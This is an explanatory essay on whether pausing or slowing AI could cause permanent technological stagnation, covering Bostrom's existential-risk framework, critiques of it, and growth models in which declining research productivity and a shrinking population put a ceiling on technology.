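# Permanent technological stagnation as a cost of slowing frontier technology

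## What permanent stagnation means and how slowing technology could cause it

Permanent technological stagnation is a future in which humanity survives but its technology stops improving for good, well below the level it could have reached. Economists have long worried about slow growth, but the idea of permanent stagnation comes from philosophers who study the survival of civilization. It now figures in the dispute over artificial intelligence. Several writers argue that governments could unintentionally cause such stagnation by holding back a powerful new technology, especially AI. Each further advance takes more research than the last, and the world's population will probably start to shrink later this century, so a society that waits too long may no longer have enough researchers to keep improving its technology.

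The more familiar worry is that a new technology can destroy civilization, and that slowing it down gives people time to make it safe. Anyone judging a proposed pause on AI has to compare this danger with that of permanent stagnation, which requires being clear about what "stagnation" and "pause" mean.

### Existential catastrophe and technological maturity

Most of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He defines an existential risk as a threat that could either wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early or drastically and permanently destroy its chances of developing well. An existential catastrophe occurs if the threat comes true, and humanity either dies out or survives but permanently loses most of its potential.

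We can't measure how much potential a civilization has lost without knowing how far it could have gone. Bostrom sets that limit at technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities that allow "a level of economic productivity and control over nature" that is "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". The laws of physics set that maximum. Nobody knows exactly what they allow, but cures for ageing and the settlement of other star systems are the usual candidates. Humanity today is far from technological maturity on almost any guess.

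In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In the third, flawed realisation, it reaches maturity but in a form that is bad beyond repair. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in good shape but later permanently ruins its prospects.

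Permanent stagnation can take three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, people lose much of their present economic and technological capacity and never regain it. In recurrent collapse, civilization collapses and rebuilds in an endless cycle. In plateauing, technology levels off without a collapse, perhaps somewhat above today's level. A moratorium destroys no factories or knowledge, so the concern about slowing technology is that it could lead to a plateau.

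The plateau is also the hardest of these outcomes to see as a catastrophe. Many people would find it tolerable to live in a world that kept roughly today's technology forever, with its hospitals, elections and occasional wars. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe because the loss is permanent and because he measures it against everything a mature civilization could have done. Not everyone accepts that standard. *Democratising Risk*, a critical study of existential risk research, describes the approach behind it as techno-utopian.

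### Slower growth, delays, pauses and plateaus

Suppose that researchers, if left alone, would develop a treatment that stops ageing and have it ready in 2040. Four things could keep it from being ready by then.

Growth could slow without stopping. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, its level doubles in about 35 years; at 1 percent, doubling takes about 70. Advances arrive later, but at any steady positive rate they still arrive. The economist Tyler Cowen described something close to this in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*. Baskin, in *Progress Studies*, quotes him as saying that the United States was stuck on a "technological plateau", "waiting for the next major growth revolution". Cowen's plateau is temporary, whereas Bostrom's is permanent. Slow growth can still turn into permanent stagnation if the rate keeps falling. Growth that starts at 2 percent a year and loses a fiftieth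 of its rate every year never quite stops, but the level of technology never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting point.

A delay of known length moves the treatment from 2040 to, say, 2060. The harm can be terrible. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 1.2 billion over twenty years, and the treatment might have saved many of those people. But after 2060 progress continues, twenty years behind where it would have been. A current proposal for this kind of delay is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China make a verified deal under which superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, arrives in 2040 rather than within the next few years. The economy in the scenario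 still grows very fast in the meantime.

When a pause is indefinite, nobody can know at the outset whether a treatment it holds back will arrive in 2060, in 2200 or never. Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) defines such a pause as restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire and have no fixed, predictable expiry. The restrictions need not last for ever. Barnett put the chance that society would impose them at between 10 and 50 percent.

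The last possibility is a permanent plateau. The treatment never arrives, nor does anything that would have built on it, and every generation after 2040 ages and dies as people do now. Unlike the harm from the twenty-year delay, which could be totalled, this harm keeps growing for as long as there are people. The distinction between a delay and a plateau matters a great deal in the literature. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a delay of over ten million years could be worth accepting if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point, but that calculation only makes sense if the delay ends.

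"Slowdown" is the general word for any deliberate policy that makes a technology arrive later. A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met, such as proof that a system is safe, while a permanent ban is meant to last forever. People who discuss AI do not always distinguish between these. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that when long-termists, forecasters and activists held an online debate about pausing AI in 2023, they could not agree on what they meant by "pause", even though they all thought AI was dangerous.

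Who pauses also matters, and Bostrom distinguishes three cases. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to do extra safety work, but that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer because lifting it takes a political decision. A tightly enforced international prohibition leaves no place where development could continue, so it has the best chance of holding and also, in his view, the greatest risk of becoming permanent relinquishment.

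Even a permanent ban does not by itself produce a plateau. Many countries ban human cloning, and their technology continues to improve. A ban on one technology stops overall progress only if the others cannot mature without it. That is a strong claim to make about AI, and the case for it rests on AI's possible role as a researcher.

### Progress studies and existential-risk studies

Two intellectual movements have shaped the question. One is "Progress Studies", a new discipline that Cowen and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, called for in a July 2019 article in *The Atlantic*. Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), an extract posted on Cowen's blog, defines progress as the combined economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advance that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Cowen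 and Collison complained that no broad movement existed to understand progress or speed it up. The new field would study successful people, institutions, policies and cultures, and then "concoct policies and prescriptions" from what it found (quoted in AIER's *What is Progress Studies?*, 2019). Coyle (2019), herself an economist, reported a flurry of indignation from scholars who pointed to the large body of existing work. The movement grew anyway. Collison lists the magazine *Works in Progress* and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy among the responses, and Jason Crawford's blog *The Roots of Progress* became an institute. These writers most fear that progress will falter, through bad institutions or a culture in which people no longer want it, and that people will go on dying of conditions that faster progress would have cured.

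Existential-risk studies is about two decades old. According to *Democratising Risk*, its scholars try to identify existential and global catastrophic risks, their possible causes, their ethical implications and ways to prevent them. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the field much of its moral starting point. He argued that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom supplied the definitions. Toby Ord brought the subject to general readers with *The Precipice* (2020), in which he estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The field's main fear is an irreversible mistake. Lists of possible ones usually put engineered pandemics and misaligned AI at the top and stagnation much further down.

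In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a conversation with Crawford, Clara Collier traces progress studies and effective altruism, the charitable movement in which much work on existential risk takes place, to the same milieu of Californian technologists and policy-minded economists. They also discuss how both movements treat technology as the main force in human affairs and want to steer it. The argument about permanent stagnation combines the fear for growth found in progress studies with effective altruism's habit of counting losses over the whole of the future. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to stagnation.

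### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A permanent plateau would lose most of the future's value. This is a moral premise, and it is strongest on an impersonal view, which counts the welfare of people who may or may not come to exist. If a mature civilization could support vastly more and better lives than the present one, a world that never gets there forgoes nearly all of them.

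2. Research is getting harder, while the supply of researchers will shrink. Research productivity, the growth in technology obtained per unit of research effort, has been falling, and growth has continued because countries kept adding researchers. That cannot go on if populations contract. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, gives a peak in the world fertility rate of over 5 children per woman in 1965 and a later figure of 2.3, not far above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population level.

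3. Nothing but advanced AI is likely to make up the shortfall. AI that can do the work of human researchers would add to the research workforce without anyone having to be born. Barnett makes the same point about labour in general: AI that substitutes for workers would enormously expand the effective labour supply. Other remedies exist on paper, such as higher birth rates, and the premise is that they will probably be too weak or too late.

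4. A slowdown may outlast its purpose, or the period in which progress is still possible. Among the ways a pause could go wrong, Bostrom lists a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". A pause could also end exactly as planned and still have used up decades in which there were enough people to do the research.

5. A plateau is itself dangerous. A civilization that has nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens but cannot advance to better defences keeps running the same risk every year, and at a constant one in a thousand it has only an even chance of lasting about 700 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, writing in Works in Progress' *Securing Posterity*, concluded that without growth "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk". In the growth model of his 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, even a short spell of stagnation substantially lowers the chance of long-run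 survival.

Any assessment of a slowdown should include the chance that it causes permanent stagnation. The expected loss is the added probability of permanent stagnation multiplied by what would be lost if it happened, and this adds to the lives and income lost during the delay itself. A pause that averts a large risk of extinction could still be well worth having despite this expected loss.

A slowdown can lead to a plateau in two ways, which depend on different premises. The first is a ban on AI that never ends. In that case, the number of human researchers matters only because it determines whether they could reach technological maturity without AI, which a world with a growing population might slowly do. The second is a pause that ends too late. This requires research productivity to fall, the number of researchers to shrink, and no substitute for AI to exist, all at once. If any of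 these conditions is missing, a treatment due in 2040 still arrives, but in 2060 or 2100.

A person can therefore accept some of the premises and reject others. Someone who expects birth rates to recover has little reason to fear a thirty-year pause but may still fear one that governments never lift. Someone with a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, may be untroubled by the loss of trillions of future people but still strongly oppose a long pause, because for people alive now a treatment that comes in 150 years is no better than one that never comes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly doom humanity, propose a treaty of unlimited duration against it. By Bostrom's account, they want humanity to build it eventually, and they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered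 geniuses to help do so safely. They too reject permanent stagnation as a goal, but they dispute the premise that only AI could replace the missing researchers.

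## How bad a permanent plateau would be compared with extinction

Most people would much prefer a world that never advanced beyond today's technology to human extinction. The first premise of the stagnation argument makes the gap between these outcomes look small. This premise rests on a calculation of how large the future could be and a moral view about what counts as a loss.

### The price of a second's delay

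In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. He imagines a mature civilization spread across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, with about 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom converts this to about 10²⁹ lives per second. Dividing by the roughly three billion seconds in a century gives a figure closer to 3 × 10²⁸, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

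Bostrom also gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated brain is a person. If ten billion biological humans lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

On these numbers, settling space one second sooner would create more people than have ever lived, but Bostrom argues that the same reasoning makes the chance of settling it at all far more important than the date. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. He doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed. Galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose that the usable future lasts one billion years and that a settled supercluster produces value at a steady rate throughout. A delay of ten million years then loses one percent of the total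 value. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point adds at least one percent to the expected total, which roughly offsets the delay. An even longer delay is acceptable if the future is longer or if success was doubtful to begin with. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian's priorities "number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

The calculation assumes that a person's welfare counts no less because many other happy people exist or because it comes later. Bostrom thinks both assumptions can be loosened somewhat. For instance, someone who also values diversity may see less and less value in adding similar lives, but will reach much the same answer as long as a significant part of what she values still adds up across lives.

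### Cheap delays and expensive plateaus

On the same billion-year scale, a twenty-year pause on AI loses one fifty-millionth of the future, while a permanent plateau loses almost all of it. If the pause has more than a one in fifty million chance of ending in a permanent plateau, that risk accounts for most of the pause's expected loss. Whether the pause is worthwhile then depends on how much it changes the risks of extinction and permanent stagnation. It is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points and raises the risk of permanent stagnation by one, but not if the figures are reversed.

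People who favour caution often cite Bostrom's paper, and it supports patience. But he wants to maximize the probability that settlement "will eventually occur", and a permanent ban lowers that probability, as extinction does. Later use of his phrase has moved towards this concern. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry written for effective altruists, Bostrom used the phrase for the cost of a delayed expansion, but writers now usually use it for the cost of one that fails or goes wrong.

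Some effective altruists who worry that humanity will never build advanced AI conclude that permanent stagnation would be about as great a loss as extinction. If misaligned AI kills everyone this century, they give the future a value of zero. If humanity is too afraid to build advanced AI, they think it might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people live now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes it out. They value this at perhaps a billionth of what was possible, which is barely different from zero when compared with a future that achieves half its potential. They also assume that humanity cannot reach maturity without AI, which is a separate claim.

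By Bostrom's figures, even a billionth overstates the plateau's value. Ten billion people living century-long lives for 100,000 years makes 10¹³ lives. His mature civilization, spread across the supercluster, would produce that many in under a second, even counting only biological humans. But the plateau is nearly worthless only by that comparison, since 10¹³ lives is, on the usual estimates, more than eighty times the number of people who have lived so far.

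The comparison also leaves out the possibility that a stagnant civilization might start advancing again, which an extinct one cannot do. Suppose that in each century it has a one in a thousand chance of restarting progress and the same chance of being destroyed. It would have an even chance of escaping, after an average wait of about 50,000 years, a trivial delay on Bostrom's scale. Such a plateau would preserve roughly half the expected value of the future. A plateau is nearly as bad as extinction only if it is almost impossible to leave or so dangerous that the civilization dies before it escapes.

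### A delay that existential-risk writers welcome

By Bostrom's reasoning, even a long delay sacrifices little, and people who accept that reasoning have proposed very long ones. *Long reflection*, another reference entry from the effective altruist community, describes a period in which humanity, having reduced existential risk to an acceptable level, works out what is of value before doing anything irreversible with the universe's resources. Ord and MacAskill are its best-known advocates. *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes several suggested lengths. Ord's is "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill once said that it might last a million years. MacAskill also imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he called "absolutely nothing" for a species that may be around for billions. He is right by the arithmetic above, since 10,000 years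 is a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future.

These writers can support a long reflection and still worry about a long pause on AI now, because the reflection begins only after humanity has reached what Ord calls existential security. *What is existential security* interprets this as total risk staying low across all future time. This is demanding because even a small constant risk adds up over a million years, so the risk in each century must either keep falling or be tiny from the start. MacAskill also places the reflection at a time when people have far more technological power than they do today. They would be holding off on settling other stars, and could already have cured the diseases that a pause in the 2020s might leave untreated.

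*For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never intended the long reflection as an exact proposal, but critics still object to its order of events. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* points out that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Creating either would be the kind of momentous political choice that people were supposed to put off until they had reflected.

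*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a society without growth may also become worse at thinking. War and commerce punish people who misunderstand the world, and engineering rewards careful reasoning. Without such pressures, ideas could spread because they are enjoyable to believe or because they help believers claim resources. A society that stops growing also becomes close to zero-sum, so people put their effort into political manoeuvring and use moral arguments against their rivals. The essay grants that MacAskill does not clearly rule out economic growth during the reflection, though a ban on leaving the solar system would eventually limit it. Its evidence is mostly illustrative, such as the claims that businesses are less prone to groupthink than universities and that Japan produced no great advance while it was closed to the world. This is too little to establish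 a general law. Still, advocates of a pause want it partly to gain time to think, which assumes that people will use the time well.

### When faster progress adds nothing

The arguments so far have all treated delay as at least slightly harmful. Ord questions this in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a paper on the website of the research organisation Forethought. He asks what would happen if all progress, moral and institutional as well as technological, came a year early. The standard answer is that life keeps getting better, so every later year would be a little better than it would otherwise have been. Ord objects that this leaves out humanity's eventual end, and that the value of advancing progress depends on whether that end would also come a year sooner.

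In a toy example that shows the difference, humanity has five periods left, and quality of life starts at 1 and rises by 1 each period. Progress then jumps one period ahead.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| One period ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| One period ahead, end comes one period sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none | 14 |

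When progress jumps ahead, people skip the period at quality 1. If an asteroid or the death of the sun sets the end date, they gain a period at quality 6 that they would never have reached otherwise. But if the end comes from progress itself, for example from an invention that lets almost anyone destroy civilization, they also reach that invention sooner, so they lose the period at quality 1 and gain no later one. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

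A slowdown makes people live through the first period twice. If the end date is fixed, the total falls from 15 to 11. If the end moves back along with everything else, the total rises to 16, so the slowdown does some good. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, but he notes that the two possible errors may differ greatly in size. If the final years would be ten times as good as present ones, faster progress breaks even at a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed, because people give up one ordinary year for a one in ten chance of a year worth ten. A slowdown would also break even at those odds, and it would do harm on average if the final years were better or a fixed end were more likely.

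Economists often avoid the question by discounting, which means giving less weight to welfare the later it comes. Faster progress can then look good even if it shortens humanity's future. Ord finds this troubling, since it benefits people now at the expense of those who would have lived last. Discounting also undoes Bostrom's asymmetry. At 1 percent a year, welfare a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of welfare today, so the supercluster adds almost nothing to the total. A twenty-year delay, by contrast, reduces the value of everything it postpones by 18 percent.

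Ord's argument is about the timing of progress. He says it does not undermine the claim that "progress is better than stasis", or the case for protecting progress if it is fragile. In the toy example, a plateau with a fixed end date would hold quality at 1 for all five periods and total only 5, which is far worse than any of the delays. But a plateau can be better if progress would cause extinction, because a civilization on a plateau never reaches the fatal invention. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below one in a thousand per century, so a society that faced only natural threats could expect to last more than a thousand centuries. A thousand periods at quality 1 are worth much more than five periods that total 15. Someone who is sure that further technology would soon be fatal therefore has a reason to prefer even a permanent plateau, provided that existing technology would not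 cause extinction anyway.

Ord would rather change the direction of progress than its overall speed. Even if advancing all kinds of progress together were harmful, advancing moral and institutional progress might still be good. Advancing the other kinds would then be more harmful than advancing everything together, which could be a reason to delay technological and scientific progress while moral and institutional progress catches up. Many supporters of an AI pause want something close to this selective slowdown.

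### Whether the future is really that large

Bostrom's calculation depends on civilization lasting an extremely long time. *Summary: High risk, low reward* outlines a model that weights each future century by the chance that humanity survives that long. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. Under any constant risk, eliminating the risk in one century is worth only as much as one century of life.

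Delays also do more harm in the same model. At a 20 percent risk of extinction per century, a hundred-year delay removes a fifth of the expected value of technological maturity, because there is a one in five chance that nobody will survive to enjoy it. A permanent plateau becomes a smaller catastrophe, because humanity loses a few better centuries rather than billions of years. The view that delays matter little and plateaus are disastrous therefore depends on the risk eventually falling very low and staying there. Bostrom assumes this when he measures the future by the lifespan of galaxies.

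### Counting only the people who will exist anyway

Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, which gives a quite different result. On this view, people who never come to exist lose nothing, so human extinction is bad because of what it does to the living. There were about six billion people when Bostrom wrote, and he assumed that each would lose forty years on average. He places this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, a huge disaster but not one that outweighs everything else. On a plateau these people would live out their normal lives, so it is much better for them than extinction, and hardly a loss at all for anyone who expects nothing from future technology.

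Counting later generations does little to change this. A policy as large as a worldwide ban on AI affects who meets whom and when they have children. Most of the people alive on a plateau in 2200 would never have existed without the ban, so they cannot say that it made their lives worse. In a footnote, Bostrom makes the general point that, on a person-affecting view, effects on which people come to exist give no moral reason to act one way or the other.

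People alive today might gain a great deal from future technology. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough that stops ageing in our lifetimes below, say, 1 percent. If such a breakthrough allowed people to live for millions or billions of years with greatly expanded minds, even a 1 percent chance could be worth an enormous amount to them. To benefit, they need humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before they die. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. Bostrom modelled this trade-off in detail in 2026.

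On this view, the harm from a slowdown grows each year as people alive today die, and stops growing once they have all died. The harm no longer depends entirely on whether the delay ends, and even a long temporary delay is a significant loss.

### Giving priority to suffering

Bostrom assumes that the lives in his supercluster would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because most people think that even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle galaxies could surely provide decent conditions. The assumption is reasonable if happy lives can make up for miserable ones. Some philosophers believe that they cannot, or at least that preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness. On these views, the size of a mature civilization is a reason to fear it, because even a tiny proportion of terrible lives would be a huge number. If one in a million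 of 10²³ biological people had a terrible life, there would be 10¹⁷ such lives in every century, about ten million times the number of people living today.

A plateau could still be bad on this view, because it would also preserve diseases and forms of cruelty that better technology might end. Someone who thinks the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs all the good in human lives today has a reason to want faster progress towards a time without factory farms. People who give priority to reducing suffering can therefore support or oppose a slowdown, depending on whether they expect a mature civilization to spread suffering or abolish it.

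### The charge of techno-utopianism

In *Democratising Risk*, first posted in December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp reject the standard by which a plateau counts as a catastrophe. The approach they call techno-utopian combines transhumanism, the belief that there is value in developing beyond present human nature; total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest possible sum of welfare; and strong longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the far future. They give the example of a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, both this world and extinction in a nuclear war are existential catastrophes.

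Two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, but on Bostrom's numbers a permanent plateau is almost as bad as extinction. Ten billion people living for a billion years would amount to about 10¹⁷ lives, and his biological civilization would match that in less than an hour. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find it absurd to equate the two outcomes. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and complain that too few studies have asked the wider public. They accept that an unpopular view may still be true, but they object to a small group of researchers building its own view into a definition and then advising governments on that basis.

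Ord defines existential risk in terms of the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential", without mentioning technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp reply in *Democratising Risk* that this only postpones the difficulty. To decide whether a plateau destroys our potential, we must already know what that potential is, which we are supposed to work out during the long reflection. They see much wider agreement about extinction, which people can condemn for the suffering it causes or for the loss of something valuable in humanity itself, without any theory about trillions of unborn people. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, goes further, arguing that definitions like these turn a glorious posthuman future from a possibility into an obligation.

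Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of a catastrophe separately from how bad various futures would be, and they want the public to deliberate about the second question. Under this approach, researchers could estimate the chance that a pause on AI leads to a plateau, but they would need some wider agreement before counting the plateau as a loss comparable to extinction. Without that agreement, a moratorium would look much less dangerous. Cremer and Kemp criticize Ord's *The Precipice* for recommending research on safe advanced AI when it could have recommended delaying or halting development.

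This criticism works best against the claim that everyone should regard a plateau as a catastrophe. It gives a convinced total utilitarian no reason to change her mind about the size of the loss. It also doesn't show that the public would accept a plateau. A billion equitable years is a very favourable case, and people asked to give up every future cure for cancer or dementia might object strongly even if they had no opinion about colonising superclusters.

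### A stable world as a goal

Some economists see an end to growth as something to aim for. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that a stationary state of wealth and population could be a considerable improvement on the competitive society around him. In the twentieth century, Herman Daly developed the idea of a steady-state economy, in which population and the stock of physical goods stay roughly constant at a level the natural world can sustain. Degrowth writers go further and want rich countries to first reduce their use of energy and materials.

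None of this requires technology to stand still. Mill expected people in a stationary state to keep improving their tools and to use the gains to work fewer hours. Daly distinguished growth, meaning more material throughput, from development, meaning better use of the same throughput. A society could follow either of them and still cure ageing, so a steady-state economy is not Bostrom's plateau. The conflict with Bostrom is mainly about expansion. He measures success by how much of the available matter and energy a civilization eventually uses, while a steady-state economist does not consider it a failure to leave most of it unused.

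A person who holds this view would weigh the particular treatments and comforts that a slowdown postpones against any harm it prevents, and would not count unsettled galaxies as a loss. If the slowdown became permanent, she would ask whether people could live well at that level of technology and whether they could sustain it. A plateau at which people exhausted their resources, or could not defend themselves against existing weapons, would fail both her test and Bostrom's.

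## How progress ends when ideas get harder to find and population shrinks

If the second premise of the stagnation argument is right, a society can stop advancing even if it bans nothing and keeps every laboratory open. Economists have measured how quickly research is getting harder, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has worked out what standard growth models imply if population declines. His equations also give a rough idea of what such a world would lose from a slowdown.

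### How much research each advance takes

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers. It calculated the number of researchers as how many people total research spending could have hired at the average wage of highly skilled workers. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, a fixed number of researchers would produce the same percentage growth every year.

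The study's best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doublings continued for decades, but by the time of the study each one took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The steady improvement in chips hid this fall in research productivity.

Farming and medicine showed a similar pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew no faster after the 1960s, even though research to raise them increased several times over. In medicine, the economists compared the years of life saved from a disease with the number of clinical trials or publications about it. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per published cancer trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one.

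For the American economy as a whole, they measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had roughly halved. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, halving about every 13 years. To keep growth steady, the United States would have had to double its research effort just as often.

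Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the analysis with three decades of data on firms in China and Germany and concluded that the decline is not confined to the United States. In his newsletter, Matt Clancy also cites a 2020 master's thesis on machine learning, in which Besiroglu measured effort by the number of people publishing on a topic and progress by scores on standard tests, such as classifying images. More effort brought no visible rise in the rate of improvement, though the thesis predates most of the growth of large language models.

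### Bushels or percentages

The main dispute is about what counts as constant progress. An essay in an OECD book illustrates it with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. Because 1.5 bushels is 1.5 percent of 100 but only 1 percent of 150, the growth rate fell by a third. Ideas about corn therefore became harder to find if progress is measured by the growth rate, as Bloom and colleagues do, but not if it is measured in bushels added per year.

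Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on an early version of the study, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Economists use it because incomes have grown by a fairly steady percentage for a long time, and they want to know what it would take for that to continue. The benchmark is sensible for that purpose, but it means that "harder to find" says only that a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth.

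A separate criticism is that the decline may come from the organisations that do research. A post on the blog Nintil points out that the result for chips depends heavily on which companies the economists include, and that including Intel sharply lowers measured productivity. Perhaps some companies got worse at research. The blogger does not offer this as a general explanation, and thinks the easy discoveries in physics probably have run out. Klüppel and Knott (2023) find that knowledge has increasing returns, so investment in research could sustain growth indefinitely, and they propose that contingent factors explain the falling productivity of corporate research. If they are right, better-run research might reverse the trend.

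These criticisms weaken the claim that easy discoveries are running out. They weaken the stagnation argument less, because in the growth model a shrinking population can stop progress even if ideas do not get harder to find.

### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

A simple version of the model has one equation:

g = θL / A^β

A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate and L is the number of researchers. The constant θ converts research into growth, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. If β is 1, they produce constant absolute gains, as with the corn researchers' 1.5 bushels. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, takes a value of about 3 from his work with Bloom. At that value, each time technology doubles, the number of researchers needed for another 1 percent of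 growth rises by a factor of 2³, or eight.

For g to stay constant, L has to grow as fast as A^β, which grows β times as fast as A. With β at 3, technology can keep growing by 1 percent a year only if the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years. A country can do this for a while by moving people from other jobs into research. But once everyone who can do research is doing it, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Technology then grows at the population growth rate divided by β, so if the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by only a third of a percent. Economists call this model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

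Recent growth has been much faster than that, largely for reasons that cannot last. In For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Leopold Aschenbrenner cites a rough calculation in which temporary "transition dynamics" account for about 1.7 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in the United States since the 1950s. Rising education is one example, since people cannot spend ever more years in school.

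In Jones's model, progress slows but never stops if the population is constant. If β is 3 and technology is now growing by 1 percent a year, the same number of researchers would raise it by 59 percent in a century. Technology would take about 230 years to double and 2,100 years to quadruple. Brink Lindsey argues in an essay for the Niskanen Center that progress would eventually cease, because people can devote only so much of their time to innovation. People living 1,500 years into such a slowdown would notice little difference between his prediction and Jones's. But in Jones's model, technology eventually passes any given level. A tenfold improvement would take about 33,000 years, which is a short time on Bostrom's billion-year scale.

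### The ceiling

When the population shrinks, technology can no longer rise without limit. The equation can be rearranged to show that A^β rises each year by βθL, so the level of technology depends only on how much research people have done in total, not on when they did it. That total grows without limit if the number of researchers stays constant, but if the number shrinks by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at today's level.

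More generally, if L shrinks at rate η, all future research is equivalent to 1/η years of today's effort. Adding it to the present level of technology gives the ceiling:

A∞/A₀ = (1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β)

Here A₀ and g₀ are technology's current level and growth rate, and A∞ is the level it approaches but never exceeds. If β is 3 and g₀ and η are both 1 percent, the expression in brackets is 1 + 3, or 4. Its cube root is about 1.59, so technology levels off 59 percent above today's level, a gain that steady 1 percent growth would produce in 46 years.

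Jones's full model also allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers may not produce twice as many ideas. Depending on how much duplication he assumes, the ceiling on income per person is 60 to 90 percent above today's level. He says technology would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to that ceiling, which is what his formula gives if the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, the formula gives about 50 to 75 years.

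The dispute over corn affects the height of the ceiling, but there is a ceiling on either measure. If β is 1, meaning that ideas do not get harder to find when progress is measured in bushels, technology levels off at twice today's level. If β is 0, as in the growth models of the early 1990s, it levels off at about 2.7 times today's level. A negative β corresponds roughly to increasing returns, where each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier, but even that may not remove the ceiling. At −0.5, the ceiling is four times today's level. It disappears only at −1 or below, where discoveries make research easier at least as fast as the loss of researchers slows it down.

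Moving more people into research would raise the ceiling only once. If a society permanently doubled the share of its people who do research, the ceiling in the main example would rise from 59 to 91 percent above today's level. Better education has a similar limit, according to Jones. To offset an endless decline in numbers, each generation would have to be more capable than the last by a constant percentage, without spending more years at school.

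### Empty Planet and Expanding Cosmos

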